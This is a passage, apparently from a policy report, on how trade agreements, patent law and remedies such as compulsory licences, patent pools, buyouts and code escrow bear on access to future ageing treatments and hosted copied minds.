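Investment rules let a foreign company bypass the national courts or challenge their decisions. Eli Lilly claimed C$500 million from Canada under NAFTA after Canadian courts struck down its patents on Strattera, for attention deficit disorder, and Zyprexa, for schizophrenia. The courts had applied a doctrine that made a patent invalid if it promised a particular benefit that the inventor could neither demonstrate nor soundly predict when filing. Lilly argued that the courts had invented this doctrine after its patents were granted, and it based its claim partly on the ground that Canada had expropriated its property.

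The arbitrators rejected the claim in March 2017. They found that the doctrine had developed gradually and that Lilly had not shown a dramatic change in the law. They ordered the company to pay about C$4.4 million, three-quarters of Canada's legal costs. Three months later, the Supreme Court of Canada abolished the doctrine in a case between other companies.

Canada won the NAFTA case that Eli Lilly brought after Canadian courts struck down two of its patents, but the arbitrators did not rule out that a court's decision on a patent could breach an investment agreement. A small country might settle such a claim rather than spend several million dollars on lawyers that it might not recover. Ageing treatments face this risk because courts that follow *Amgen v. Sanofi* will probably strike down some broad patent claims to genes that reprogram cells. Many investment agreements protect compulsory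 licences that comply with TRIPS from claims of expropriation, so a ministry should look for that clause first. The agreement that replaced NAFTA does not let American and Canadian investors sue each other's governments over new investments.

### Source code and digital locks

A rule requiring hosts to deposit copied minds in an archive could conflict with trade commitments not to demand source code. The CPTPP forbids its members to demand access to source code as a condition of importing, selling or using software owned by a company from another member. The agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico has a similar ban, which also covers algorithms expressed in the code. In October 2025 Malaysia promised the United States that it would not require American companies to hand over source code as a condition of doing business.

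A careful legislator could use the gaps in these clauses. The CPTPP ban covers only mass-market software, and a program that runs a few hundred copied minds probably would not qualify. The North American version lets a regulator or court demand code for a specific investigation, though not as a routine condition of sale. Neither ban stops a government that is buying the service from asking for the code in its contract. A deposit rule could also require the executable program and the model's settings, since neither is source code in the ordinary sense. An archive could use these to restart a copied mind but would struggle to repair it.

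Negotiators defend the bans on requiring source code as protection against governments that demand code to pass it to local competitors. This is a reasonable worry, but the bans also limit a regulator that wants to inspect every heart device or brain model before sale. The United States dropped its support for such a ban in WTO talks in 2023, saying it needed room to regulate technology companies. The resulting agreement on electronic commerce does not include one. It had 67 participants by October 2026, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026), though other members were still blocking its entry into the WTO's rules.

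American trade agreements also commonly require partners to ban bypassing digital locks, as Section 1201 does, and limit the exceptions they may allow. A country that signed one may find it harder than the United States did to let patients read the data from their own implants, because its exceptions must fit the list in the agreement.

### The effect on prices and the case for the terms

Most studies find that TRIPS-plus terms raise drug prices or delay generic drugs. In 2022, Brigitte Tenni and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of intellectual property rules and access to medicines, and found that stronger rules were generally associated with higher prices, later generics and higher costs for patients and governments. Data exclusivity stood out among the terms they examined. In 2009, Ellen Shaffer and Joseph Brenner found that data exclusivity was keeping some generics off the market in Guatemala,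 and that some drugs would face generic competition in the United States before they could in Guatemala.

Jordan signed a trade agreement with the United States in 2000. Oxfam's 2007 study of 103 medicines that had no patent in Jordan found that at least 79 percent had no generic competitor, which Oxfam blamed on data exclusivity. Oxfam campaigns against such terms, and generic makers might not have sold some of these drugs in Jordan anyway because the market is small. The finding is good evidence that exclusivity can block generics, but it probably overstates how often this happened.

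In richer countries the effect is easier to measure because the government pays for the drugs. An Australian government review estimated in 2013 that extending drug patents cost the public medicines scheme about A$240 million a year. Australia had introduced the extensions before its trade agreement with the United States, so the agreement did not cause that cost, but it made the extensions much harder to repeal.

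Trade negotiators reply that drug research is expensive, and that a country buying cheap copies benefits from research that others fund. At a WTO meeting in November 2026, some members said that companies would invest in new treatments only with strong protection, according to the WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026). Negotiators also argue that companies may launch drugs sooner where they have protection, as Cockburn and colleagues found for long patents. They add that a trade agreement is a package, so a government may knowingly accept higher medicine prices in return for selling more clothing or beef.

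The first argument is stronger for ageing treatments than for most drugs, because their long trials use up so much of the patent's term. If companies won't test a drug whose patent will expire before approval, patients gain nothing from the right to copy it. But longer protection in rich countries creates most of the incentive to run those trials, so the better argument for longer protection in Guatemala or Jordan is that companies would launch drugs there sooner. The package argument may be sound for a country as a whole, but the people who pay more for medicine are seldom the exporters who gain.

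### Pressure outside the treaties

A measure that complies with every trade agreement can still lead to US tariffs. Every year the US Trade Representative publishes the Special 301 report, a list of countries whose protection of patents and copyright it considers inadequate. Most go on a watch list or a priority watch list. Those it considers worst become "priority foreign countries", which can lead to an investigation and then tariffs. A WTO panel accepted the US law behind these tariffs in 1999 only because the United States had committed not to judge other members in breach of WTO rules before the WTO had done so. That commitment doesn't protect a country from tariffs over practices that no WTO rule covers.

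In late 2006 and early 2007, Thailand issued compulsory licences for two HIV drugs and a heart drug. Abbott, which made one of the HIV drugs, then withdrew its applications to sell several new medicines in Thailand. The United States moved Thailand to its priority watch list, citing a lack of transparency but accepting that countries may issue such licences. A few months later, it ended duty-free treatment for three Thai exports, including gold jewellery. The official reason was that these exports no longer needed help, but many in Thailand saw the decision as retaliation.

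Thailand's programme eventually covered seven medicines. Gopakumar, who advises the campaign group Third World Network, reports in *The looming spectre of ‘non-violation complaints’* that it saved $370 million over five years and treated 84,158 more patients. Those benefits probably outweighed the loss of tariff preferences on three products. The balance could be different for a poorer country that depends on one export, and the people who lose jobs in jewellery workshops are not the ones who get the drugs.

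Pressure can also ease for political reasons. After the protests over South Africa, President Clinton ordered the US government in 2000 not to press sub-Saharan African countries to give up lawful measures to improve access to HIV drugs. The order covers no other region or disease, so a country that licensed an ageing treatment could not rely on it.

In 2025 and 2026 the United States began to use tariffs more directly, and made deals with individual countries that include promises about medicines. Gopakumar reports that the US agreement with Argentina requires it to repeal a restriction on drug patents similar to India's Section 3(d). In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the new tariffs did not authorise them. The ruling left the threat of tariffs on medicines in place, because those tariffs rest on a different law, which concerns national security.

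Britain's deal with the United States, announced in December 2025, covers drug prices rather than patents. The United States had threatened a 100 percent tariff on branded drugs, and the drug company Merck had just cancelled a £1 billion research centre in London. Britain agreed to pay 25 percent more for new medicines and to limit the rebates that companies pay to the health service. It also raised the limit that NICE, which decides what England's health service should buy, normally applies to a treatment's cost for each extra year of healthy life, from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000. In return, British medicines would enter the United States free of tariffs for at least three years.

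Suppose an ageing treatment gave each patient two extra healthy years. At the top of its old range, NICE could accept a price of about £60,000. At the top of the new range, it could accept £70,000. For 100,000 patients a year, the difference would be £1 billion. The higher limit may persuade companies to launch in Britain sooner, and NICE might approve drugs it would once have refused. But unless the government adds new money, the health service will have to cut something else to cover the difference. No patent law changed, so a search of Britain's trade treaties alone would miss the promise to raise the limit.

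### Complaints about measures that break no rule

Most WTO disputes begin when one member accuses another of breaking a rule. In a non-violation complaint, a member argues that a lawful measure has deprived it of a benefit it could reasonably expect. For example, a country might promise to keep its tariff on imported fertiliser low, then subsidise its own fertiliser makers so heavily that nobody buys imports. It has kept its promise, but the exporters have lost the benefit their government bargained for. A rarer type, the situation complaint, doesn't require a measure by the other government.

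At a WTO meeting in December 2025, Colombia's delegate explained why this could matter for medicines, giving the example of a rich country that had used price controls to cut the monthly cost of insulin from $400 to $35 (quoted in IELP Blog's *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium*, 2026). A government could respect a patent fully and still face a complaint that its price controls had taken away the patent's expected value. The same argument would apply to a price cap on an anti-ageing pill.

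TRIPS barred non-violation complaints for its first five years, until the end of 1999. Members were supposed to use the time to agree when such complaints should be possible. They never agreed, and instead kept renewing a promise not to bring any. Gervais (2026), in *The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired*, calls this moratorium the most reliably renewed instrument in the WTO system. The moratorium lapsed on 30 March 2026, when ministers left their conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, without renewing it.

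The moratorium lapsed largely because of a dispute over a second moratorium, on customs duties for electronic transmissions such as downloaded books, which the United States wanted to make permanent. IISD reports that some developing countries tied the two together, so that a long extension of the duties moratorium, which they disliked, would bring a long extension of the first, which they wanted. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, had advised members in February to consider each on its own merits. The United States eventually offered to extend both to the end of 2030. *WTO General Council Meeting* (Barloon, 2026) reports that 164 members supported the compromise and two did not. Gervais names Brazil and Turkey as the countries that blocked the permanent ban on digital duties. Because the WTO decides by consensus, both moratoriums lapsed.

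### Are these complaints now possible?

The United States and Switzerland say that WTO members can bring non-violation complaints under TRIPS. The agreement applies the WTO's general rules on disputes, which include such complaints, and in their view it suspended them only for a time. Joseph Barloon, the American ambassador to the WTO, told members in May 2026 that the moratorium "will not be resurrected" and that they may now bring complaints.

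South Centre's *Pending the Moratorium* (2026) argues the opposite. It notes that TRIPS required members to examine the "scope and modalities" of such complaints and to approve recommendations by consensus. On this reading, scope includes whether the complaints should apply at all, and they remain unavailable because members have approved nothing. Most members have taken this side over the years, including developed ones such as Canada, Japan and the European Union. Colombia, India and Bangladesh put the question on the agenda of the TRIPS Council in April 2026, and members discussed it without settling it, according to SUFE's *TRIPS Council considers technology transfer, digitalization and non-violation complaints* (2026).

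The wording of TRIPS seems to favour the American reading somewhat. The agreement requires consensus to extend the five-year suspension, and no extension would be needed if the suspension continued automatically. The history of the negotiations and members' later statements favour the South Centre's reading, though the South Centre concedes that the political promise not to complain has ended. Only a WTO panel or a new agreement can settle the matter, and no panel has yet ruled on a non-violation complaint under TRIPS.

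A government that brought a non-violation complaint would find it hard to win. In a case about photographic film in the 1990s, a WTO panel held that a member can't complain about a measure it should have anticipated when it made the bargain. IELP Blog argues that price controls on medicines are so common that they should surprise nobody. Gervais thinks that complaints about weak enforcement of patents are more plausible than complaints about exceptions to them. Even if a complaint succeeded, the government that lost would not have to withdraw its measure. It would have to reach a satisfactory adjustment with the complaining government, usually by offering compensation.

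Gopakumar fears that any country issuing a compulsory licence would invite a challenge, but the American and Swiss governments have said that measures covered by TRIPS exceptions would be safe. TRIPS also explicitly protects one type of compulsory licence from these complaints, the type used to export medicines to countries that can't make their own. Price controls have neither assurance, because TRIPS does not regulate prices and so they are not an exception to it. The best defence of price controls is that everybody expected them.

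That defence would be weaker for a measure nobody had thought of in 1994. If a government made the hosts of copied minds hand their software to an archive, a foreign government could argue that negotiators could not have foreseen it. The defending government could reply that nobody in 1994 expected to profit from copied minds either, so there was no expected benefit to lose. It is unclear how a panel would decide.

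Countries may gain more by threatening these complaints than by filing them. Gervais expects the lapse to matter mainly by influencing bilateral trade talks and making governments wary of new regulations. A health ministry that is unsure whether a price cap is safe from a complaint may set a higher cap, or none, and leave no public record of why. The IELP Blog calls a complaint unlikely and notes that the United States has filed no WTO complaints of any kind since 2019.

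The WTO's appeal court has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because it lacks judges, so a losing government can often block a ruling by appealing it. Gopakumar warns against relying on this, because a growing group of members has agreed to use a substitute for appeals, and the European Union can retaliate against governments that block rulings this way. He suggests that an Indian compulsory licence could be a target. The European Union would be an unlikely complainant, though, because it has consistently opposed non-violation complaints under TRIPS.

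The moratorium had not returned by the start of December 2026. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the Council ended its October meeting without concrete decisions. The WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026) reports that on 30 November the organisation's head said no negotiating area had returned to substantive talks, and that the next ministerial conference is not due until 2028. The General Council could restore the moratorium before then, since it can act between conferences and extended the moratorium that way in December 2019, but it too decides by consensus.

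A ministry should also search its own trade agreements for the words "non-violation" and "nullification or impairment". Gopakumar reports that several free trade agreements tie their patent chapters to the WTO moratorium, so its end may now let partner countries bring complaints under those agreements without going to the WTO.

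## Choosing a way to widen access

Once a ministry knows what its trade agreements permit, it needs a remedy for the obstacle its patients face. Overriding a patent does not widen access if no other company can make the treatment, and a cheap copy reaches few people if nobody pays for it. Governments have tried most remedies on medicines and a few on software.

| Remedy | What it needs | Record | How it fails |
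|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licence or patent pool | A willing owner and capable rival makers | Lenacapavir at $40 a year for 120 countries | The owner leaves countries out, or makers skip unprofitable parts |
| Compulsory licence | A law that allows it and a capable maker | Sorafenib in India, 97 percent cheaper | Trade pressure, secret know-how, data exclusivity |
| US government rights in patents | Officials willing to use them | Cheap antibiotics for the armed forces around 1960 | Officials rarely use them |
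| Buyout or lump-sum purchase | A large budget | Hepatitis C cures for all in Australia | The government overpays or cannot afford it |
| Payment for health gains | Funding that companies trust for decades | No full scheme yet | Governments break promises, and gains are hard to measure |
| Public production | Skilled staff and a suitable laboratory | Cell therapy in Barcelona | Output stays small |
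| A global licensing institute | A treaty that rich countries join | None exists | Rich countries stay out |
| Open code, escrow and support duties | Rules in place before users depend on the product | Linux | Nobody has the money or skill to run the code |

### Voluntary licences and patent pools

Lenacapavir, Gilead's HIV drug, prevents almost all infections with two injections a year. Its American list price is $28,218 a year, and the generic should cost about $40 in 120 low- and middle-income countries, according to ABC News' *Approval of cheap version of HIV-prevention shot raises hopes in low-income countries* (2026). Gilead licensed six generic manufacturers royalty-free.

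The licences worked quickly. Unitaid's *U.S. FDA approves first generic injectable lenacapavir for HIV prevention* (2026) reports that American regulators cleared the first generic, from Dr. Reddy's, 16 months after the original. The generic cannot be sold in the United States, where Gilead's patent is still in force, but the clearance speeds approval elsewhere. The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026) announced on 25 November that doses had reached Zambia. An older preventive pill, approved in the United States in 2012, took three years to reach sub-Saharan Africa and another five to spread widely there, according to NPR's *The drug lenacapavir is a mighty weapon against HIV* (2026).

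Gilead was the only producer of lenacapavir until the generic arrived, and demand far exceeded its supply, according to Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026). A health centre in Mbarara, Uganda, received 40 doses in April 2026 and 70 in June, and the June doses ran out within ten days, according to ABC News' *Promising new HIV-prevention drug is hard to find where it's most needed* (2026). The Global Fund hopes to reach 3 million people by the end of 2028, while the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a charity that helped arrange the generic, estimates that 20 million people need preventive HIV medicine. At $40 per person per year, the drug would cost $120 million a year for 3 million people and $800 million for 20 million, excluding staff and HIV tests.

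Gilead's licences for its HIV prevention injection leave out 14 Latin American countries, including Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Peru. Médecins Sans Frontières objects in allAfrica's *Gilead, Governments Must Make HIV Prevention Medicine More Accessible* (2026) that those four countries hosted trials of the drug. Brazil tried to negotiate a lower price and a transfer of the technology, but Gilead turned down its offer in July, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Farmacêutica recusa oferta do Brasil por injeção semestral contra HIV* (2026). In September Gilead (2026) announced that it would supply the region through the Pan American Health Organization, which buys medicines jointly for its members. Make Medicines Affordable's *A pathway is not access* (2026) pointed out that the announcement gave no price, quantities or delivery dates. A company gives up little revenue by licensing a drug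 to the poorest countries but has much more to lose in Brazil or Mexico, so middle-income countries should expect to be left out of licences for a drug against ageing too.

A licence allows a company to make a product but does not usually require it to. People starting lenacapavir must take four tablets over the first two days, along with their first injections. Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026) reports that one licensed manufacturer did not plan to make the tablets and another was months from applying for approval. Gilead said that supplying generic versions was now up to its licensees. Make Medicines Affordable campaigns for cheaper drugs and may be stressing the worst case, but its account is plausible, since each new user buys the tablets once and the injections for years. A patent owner could prevent the problem by licensing only companies that agree to supply every part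 of a treatment.

A patent pool collects licences from several owners and offers them to manufacturers together. Unitaid, an agency that funds access to medicines, set up the Medicines Patent Pool in 2010. The pool's licences for the HIV drug dolutegravir are part of the reason the Global Fund can buy a modern combination treatment cheaply. A pool is most useful when one product needs several companies' patents, as a reprogramming therapy might. The economists Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman found that including a drug in the pool led to many more licences but a much smaller rise in sales.

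### The conditions for a compulsory licence

If the owner refuses to license a patent, a government can grant a license without the owner's consent. Article 31 of TRIPS sets the conditions, and the Congressional Research Service's *Compulsory Licensing of Patented Inventions* lists most of them.

| Article 31, in order | What it would mean for an ageing pill |
|---|---|
| (a) Decide each case on its merits | Parliament cannot license all ageing treatments at once |
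| (b) First seek a licence on reasonable terms, for a reasonable time | The government may skip this in an emergency, or to supply public clinics without profit |
| (c) Limit the licence to its purpose | A licence to supply public clinics would not cover private sales |
| (d) Make it non-exclusive | The owner can keep selling, and the government can license others |
| (e) Do not let the licensee sell it separately | It can pass only with the business that uses it |
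| (f) Supply mainly the home market | A small country cannot rely on exports to pay for a factory |
| (g) End it if the reasons disappear and are unlikely to return | The owner can ask for a review after cutting its price, though the licensee's legitimate interests count too |
| (h) Pay the owner adequately, considering the licence's economic value | The government must set a royalty, with no fixed rate to follow |
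| (i) and (j) Allow independent review of the licence and the payment | The owner can go to court |
| (k) Waive (b) and (f) if the owner has broken competition law | The licensee could export freely |
| (l) Meet extra conditions if the licence is for using a second patent that depends on the first | The second invention must be an important advance, and its owner must license it in return |

TRIPS does not define "adequate remuneration" or an emergency, and the Congressional Research Service noted in 2014 that no tribunal had yet interpreted these conditions. It also noted that the mere existence of a compulsory licensing law can help a manufacturer bargain. That would explain why Gilead extended its hepatitis C licences to Malaysia while the government was preparing to act.

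Some countries have accepted tighter rules. The free trade agreement between the United States and Australia allows compulsory licences only to remedy anti-competitive conduct, for public non-commercial use or in an emergency. In the last two cases, it also bars the government from demanding the owner's unpublished know-how. That restriction would matter much more for a gene therapy than for a pill.

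### Licences in India, Brazil, Thailand and Colombia

India's best-known compulsory licence covered sorafenib, a drug for advanced kidney and liver cancer. Bayer charged 280,428 rupees a month and reached about 2 percent of eligible patients. Indian law allows a licence three years after a patent is granted if the owner fails to meet the public's reasonable needs, charges an unaffordable price or does not work the patent in India. The patent office found against Bayer on all three grounds.

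In March 2012 India granted Natco a compulsory licence to sell a copy of Bayer's cancer drug sorafenib for 8,800 rupees a month, 97 percent less than Bayer's price. A year's supply still cost more than the average Indian earned in a year. Natco had to treat at least 600 poor patients a year for free and pay Bayer 6 percent of its sales, later raised to 7 percent, or 616 rupees for each month of treatment. The courts upheld the licence, but by the end of 2025 India had issued no other for its own market and had refused at least two applications.

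Brazil issued a compulsory licence for the HIV drug efavirenz in 2007, after the government rejected Merck's offer of 30 percent off its price of $1.59 a day as too little. Brazil imported Indian copies for about 45 cents a day and paid Merck a royalty of 1.5 percent. Farmanguinhos, a state laboratory, needed until 2009 to deliver its own version, even though efavirenz is an ordinary chemical. Without the Indian suppliers, the licence would not have helped Brazilian patients in its first two years.

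Thailand's compulsory licences widened treatment, though Abbott withheld new medicines and the United States applied trade pressure. In 2016, Colombia considered licensing Novartis's cancer drug imatinib but, under foreign pressure, cut its price by 44 percent instead. Colombia issued its first compulsory licence in 2024, for the HIV drug dolutegravir. This allowed the government to buy generics that cost less than $50 per patient a year on the international market, a small fraction of the price charged by ViiV, the patent owner.

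### Licences for export and in a crisis

Condition (f) creates a problem for countries that have no drug factories and must import copies. In 2003 the WTO agreed on a special system for exports, which is now Article 31bis of TRIPS. The importing country tells the WTO how much it needs, and the exporting country then licenses a company to make that amount. The company must mark the pills so that nobody diverts them to richer markets.

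According to *Pharmaceutical Patents and Economic Inequality* (Pogge, 2023), Rwanda is the only country that has ever received medicine through the WTO's system for exporting drugs made under compulsory licence. Canada passed a law to use the system in 2004, but the Canadian company Apotex did not send HIV pills to Rwanda until 2008 and 2009, and it said afterwards that it would not go through the process again. In 2021 Bolivia asked to import Covid-19 vaccines from another Canadian company, which never obtained a licence. WTO members loosened the export rules for Covid-19 vaccines in 2022, but at a WTO meeting in November 2026 one member blamed bureaucracy for how little the change had been used.

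In 2025 the European Union adopted a regulation that lets the European Commission issue a single compulsory licence for all member states. It applies only during a declared crisis and after attempts at a voluntary agreement fail. It would therefore be useful in a pandemic but almost irrelevant to treatments for ageing, for which each member state would have to rely on its own law.

### The American government's rights

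Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, American universities can patent inventions that they make with federal money, but the funding agency keeps a "march-in right" to license others. The agency can use it if the patent's owner

- does not take effective steps to put the invention to use;
- does not reasonably satisfy health and safety needs;
- does not meet federal requirements for public use; or
- grants an exclusive licence without requiring substantial manufacture in the United States.

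Campaigners argue that a company fails to satisfy health needs when it charges a very high price. The National Institutes of Health has rejected this argument several times, most recently in 2023 over the prostate cancer drug Xtandi, which it said was widely available. No agency had completed a march-in by the end of 2025. In August 2025 the Commerce Department told Harvard that it was starting the process against the university's federally funded patents, but this was part of a wider political quarrel and had nothing to do with drug prices.

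Harvard's patent on the ER-100 method came from federally funded research, so march-in rights could in principle apply to it. They would not cover Life Biosciences' patent on its own two-virus version unless federal money also funded that work.

Section 1498 of the US judicial code is a broader power that covers any American patent. The government can use an invention, or have a contractor make it, and the owner can only sue for reasonable compensation. Around 1960 the armed forces bought cheap foreign copies of the antibiotic tetracycline under this law. During the 2001 anthrax attacks, the health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, and the company roughly halved the price. But Section 1498 does not force an owner to hand over know-how and, like march-in, does not end data exclusivity.

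### Paying inventors in other ways

In 1839 the French government gave the inventors of an early kind of photography pensions for life and made the process free to use everywhere except England, where Daguerre, one of the inventors, had patented it. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a modern version in 1998. Under his plan, the government invites companies to bid for a patent to learn roughly what it is worth, then pays the owner that amount plus a premium and lets everyone use the invention. Occasionally it sells the patent to the winning bidder instead, so that bidders have a reason to make honest offers.

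A buyout works best for something cheap to copy. Even then, one country may not be able to afford a treatment for everybody. In the South African calculation, the company earned R150.5 billion a year by selling only to the rich. Ten more years of that income would be about R1.5 trillion, roughly a third of what all households earn in a year. A buyer would pay somewhat less because the company would get the money sooner. Australia kept its hepatitis C deal affordable by paying for five years of supply and leaving the patent with Gilead.

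Prizes reward an inventor for reaching a set target. The XPRIZE Foundation has offered up to $101 million for a treatment that makes people's muscles, minds and immune systems at least ten years younger within a year. A prize can speed up research, but it lowers the treatment's price only if the rules require the winner to license the invention or sell it cheaply.

Thomas Pogge, a philosopher at Yale, and the economist Aidan Hollis propose a Health Impact Fund, which would divide a fixed sum each year among the owners of registered medicines according to how much each medicine had improved health. Companies that chose to join would sell the medicine at around the cost of production and receive ten yearly payments, after which anyone could copy the medicine. Pogge argues that under such a fund Gilead would have made money by finding poor people with hepatitis C and making sure they finished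 treatment.

The fund would have to be large. Olivier Wouters and colleagues estimated in 2020 that developing a new drug typically costs about $1 billion. If governments put in $6 billion a year, the fund could pay 60 medicines an average of $100 million each a year. If it paid each medicine for ten years, it could add about six new ones annually. An ageing treatment that helped billions of people might take so much of the money that makers of malaria drugs would leave the fund.

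Allen Buchanan, Tony Cole and Robert Keohane, who discuss an earlier version of the scheme in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), doubt that companies would trust governments to keep paying. In 1970 rich countries pledged to work towards giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid. In 2007 only five small European countries gave more than that, and the United States gave 0.16 percent. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane also doubt that anyone could separate one drug's effect from changes in diet, sanitation and other care. The effect of a drug against ageing would be even harder to measure, because the benefit of a pill taken at 50 might appear long after the ten payments had ended. Until then, the fund would have to rely on unproven blood tests of biological age.

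### Public production

The Hospital Clínic in Barcelona makes its own CAR-T therapy for leukaemia. A campaign by the mother of Ariana Benedé, a teenager with the disease, helped pay for the early work. Spain's drug regulator authorised the treatment in 2021, and the health service paid about €89,000 per patient, while commercial products had list prices of more than €300,000.

Spain used a European rule called the hospital exemption, which lets hospitals treat their own patients with custom-made cell and gene therapies without Europe-wide approval. Production must be non-routine and stay within one country. The hospital must still follow quality rules, and the exemption does not protect it from patent claims. These limits make the exemption better suited to treating a few hundred cancer patients than to providing an ageing treatment to millions.

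Some of the savings in Barcelona came from leaving out profit and shipping, but €89,000 is still far more than most people without insurance can afford. Lower wages also help reduce the price. ImmunoACT, an Indian company that grew out of a public university, launched a CAR-T therapy in 2023 at about $50,000. Public production can be especially useful when a company no longer wants to sell a treatment, as happened with Strimvelis. A health ministry could pay a hospital laboratory to learn the process while the company's scientists are still there to teach it.

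### A proposed Global Institute for Justice in Innovation

Governments that issue compulsory licences today act alone and face any retaliation alone. Buchanan and colleagues propose a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, created by treaty, to authorise such licences together. It would act when an invention was spreading so slowly that people suffered severe deprivation, or were dominated by or shut out from those who had it. It would cover any patented or copyrighted technology. The process would go in stages:

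1. Staff put the invention on a watchlist and notify the owner privately.
2. If access does not improve, the institute publishes a warning.
3. Its head announces a plan to license named rights in a particular country for a set period, and invites comments for perhaps 45 to 60 days.
4. An assembly votes on the plan.
5. The owner gets a last chance to widen access before the country concerned decides whether to issue the licence.

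A licence would last between one and ten years, and the owner would keep its rights everywhere else. The institute would pay the owner directly, so that royalties did not raise the price of the copies. The payment would be less than monopoly profits but still a substantial return, and could include extra for sharing unpublished manufacturing know-how. An appeals tribunal would check that the institute had followed its own procedures. Governments and companies that punished a country for using a licence would go on a public probation list, with steeper penalties for repeat offences.

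The suggested assembly has 32 seats, divided equally among rich countries, developing countries, charities and other non-governmental organisations, and companies that own patents. An immediate licence would require a large overall majority and a majority in at least three of the four groups. If the overall threshold were two-thirds, or 22 votes, the developing countries and the charities would be six votes short even if they all voted together. Four rich countries and four companies could also block a licence by denying both their groups a majority. Buchanan and colleagues wanted to deny any one group a veto, but companies and their home governments often have similar interests. The proposal would relax the rule after about a year, which would reduce the problem but keep patients waiting.

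The proposal dates from 2009, and no government has set up anything like it. It appeals to rich countries mainly because a predictable procedure might replace surprise licences, and a company that won its case could defend its reputation. Developing countries would formally keep the right to act alone, but Buchanan and colleagues concede that a country would find it hard to defend a licence that the institute had rejected or never considered. A cautious institute could therefore leave patients worse off. The institute would also do little about treatments that are expensive to make, because it targets monopoly pricing.

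### Keeping software running

Publishing a program's code helps most when other people already know how to run it. If Second Sight had published the code for its retinal implant on the company's last day, few of the implant's users could have done much with it.

Portable formats let a customer move data to another supplier. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to let customers switch providers and take their data with them, and bans charges for switching from January 2027. The Act protects suppliers' trade secrets, so a company hosting copied minds might have to release a person's stored data but could refuse to release the program that runs the copy. Neuroscientists already exchange models of small brain circuits in open formats such as NeuroML and SONATA, which could be the starting point for a standard for copied minds.

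Under code escrow, an independent agent holds a copy of a program and releases it if the owner goes bankrupt or stops support. Business customers often write this into contracts. The copy can be useless if it is an old version, lacks the keys needed for a device to accept it, or needs equipment that is no longer sold. The agent should therefore rebuild the program from the deposited files at least once a year and test it on a real device.

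A legal duty to support users adds people who can repair the product, but a bankrupt company cannot fulfil it. In mining, governments often address this problem by requiring companies to set aside cleanup money before they dig. If Second Sight had deposited $10,000 for each of its 350 retinal implants, the fund would have held $3.5 million when the company stopped supporting them, perhaps enough to pay a few engineers for several years. From the end of 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will generally require makers of connected products to supply security updates for at least five years, but it excludes medical devices, which have their own rules.

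### Whether the remedies discourage invention

Companies may invest less in research if they expect to lose their monopoly. Pogge accepts that one remedy, having all the world's health systems buy drugs together, would have this effect, because the buyers could dictate prices and investors would stop spending billions on new drugs.

The effect of a compulsory licence on research depends on how much revenue it removes. Pierre Dubois and colleagues estimated in 2015 that when the expected market for a type of drug grows by 10 percent, companies produce about 2.3 percent more new drugs of that type. By this measure, if a country accounted for 1 percent of expected sales and its licence removed all of that revenue, companies would produce only about a quarter of 1 percent fewer new drugs. If the lost sales were 40 percent of the world total, companies would produce about 9 percent fewer. This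 rough extrapolation suggests that poorer countries can use compulsory licences without reducing research much, while the United States would have to fund it another way.

Evidence from past compulsory licences is mixed, but most of it suggests that they do not reduce invention. After the First World War, the United States licensed German-owned chemical patents to American companies. Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena found that American inventors then patented about 20 percent more in the affected fields, and a later study by Moser and two colleagues found that the German companies also patented more. Colleen Chien examined drug companies that had to license patents in the United States in the 1980s and 1990s and found no general drop in their research. She warned, however, that a licence is more likely to discourage invention if companies expect it and the market is important to them. Both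 would be true of a treatment for ageing, since every government would want it.

Ageing drugs need long trials, which makes developing them riskier. A government that plans to license an ageing drug early could offset this risk by paying for part of the trial in return for an agreed price later. It would then share the cost of failure, which it does not do by issuing a compulsory licence after a drug succeeds.

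### Matching the remedy to the technology

If the treatment is a pill, other companies can probably make it, so the patent and data exclusivity are the main obstacles. A ministry should first ask the patent owner for a licence that covers its country or, failing that, for enough supply for everybody in return for a fixed yearly payment. It will have a stronger position if it has already found another manufacturer and prepared a compulsory licence. It also needs a law that lets its regulator approve the manufacturer's copy despite data exclusivity, if its trade agreements permit such a law. The government might not have to issue the compulsory licence, as long as the owner believes it would.

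A gene therapy requires a different approach, because a patent licence would not supply the know-how or a cheaper way of making it. The best time to act is while a university or funder still controls the patent. Harvard, for example, could have required Life Biosciences to teach a second manufacturer how to make ER-100 once the therapy was approved, though nobody outside the deal knows whether Harvard did. Funders can add such a condition to grants for the next therapy. After approval, governments can pay for hospital or state production and for research into cheaper manufacturing, and insurers can negotiate a price that depends on how well the treatment works.

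A patent licence for a hosted copied mind would be almost useless without the person's own model. The rules would have to be in force before the first customer signed. Besides the deposit with an independent archive, they should require hosts to let each customer's representative move the copy in a format another host can use. The archive would need to restart a sample of copies to check that the deposit worked, and it would need the customers' consent because each test would run a copy of a person. At the imaginary host's fee of $12,000 a year, two years of prepaid running would cost $24,000 per copy and give a family time to find another host. The archive would also need security as good as the host's, because nobody could recall a stolen copy.

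## Judging whether unequal access would concentrate power

How hard a government should push these remedies depends partly on what happens if it does nothing. People who go without a treatment lose years of life, and some writers fear that they would also fall under the control of the people who get it. The philosopher John Davis, who defends life extension, accepts in the World Economic Forum's *The ethical implications of living longer* that rich people who lived decades longer than everyone else would have more time to consolidate their advantages.

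Four separate claims lie behind the fear:

1. Longer lives would let fortunes grow larger.
2. Rulers, judges and company founders would keep their positions for longer.
3. A sole supplier could withhold treatment, or switch off a copied mind, to make people obey.
4. Whoever owned copied minds would own workers that can be duplicated.

A law that deals with one of these may do nothing about the others. For example, term limits for judges do not affect who owns a copied mind.

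### Who lives longer already

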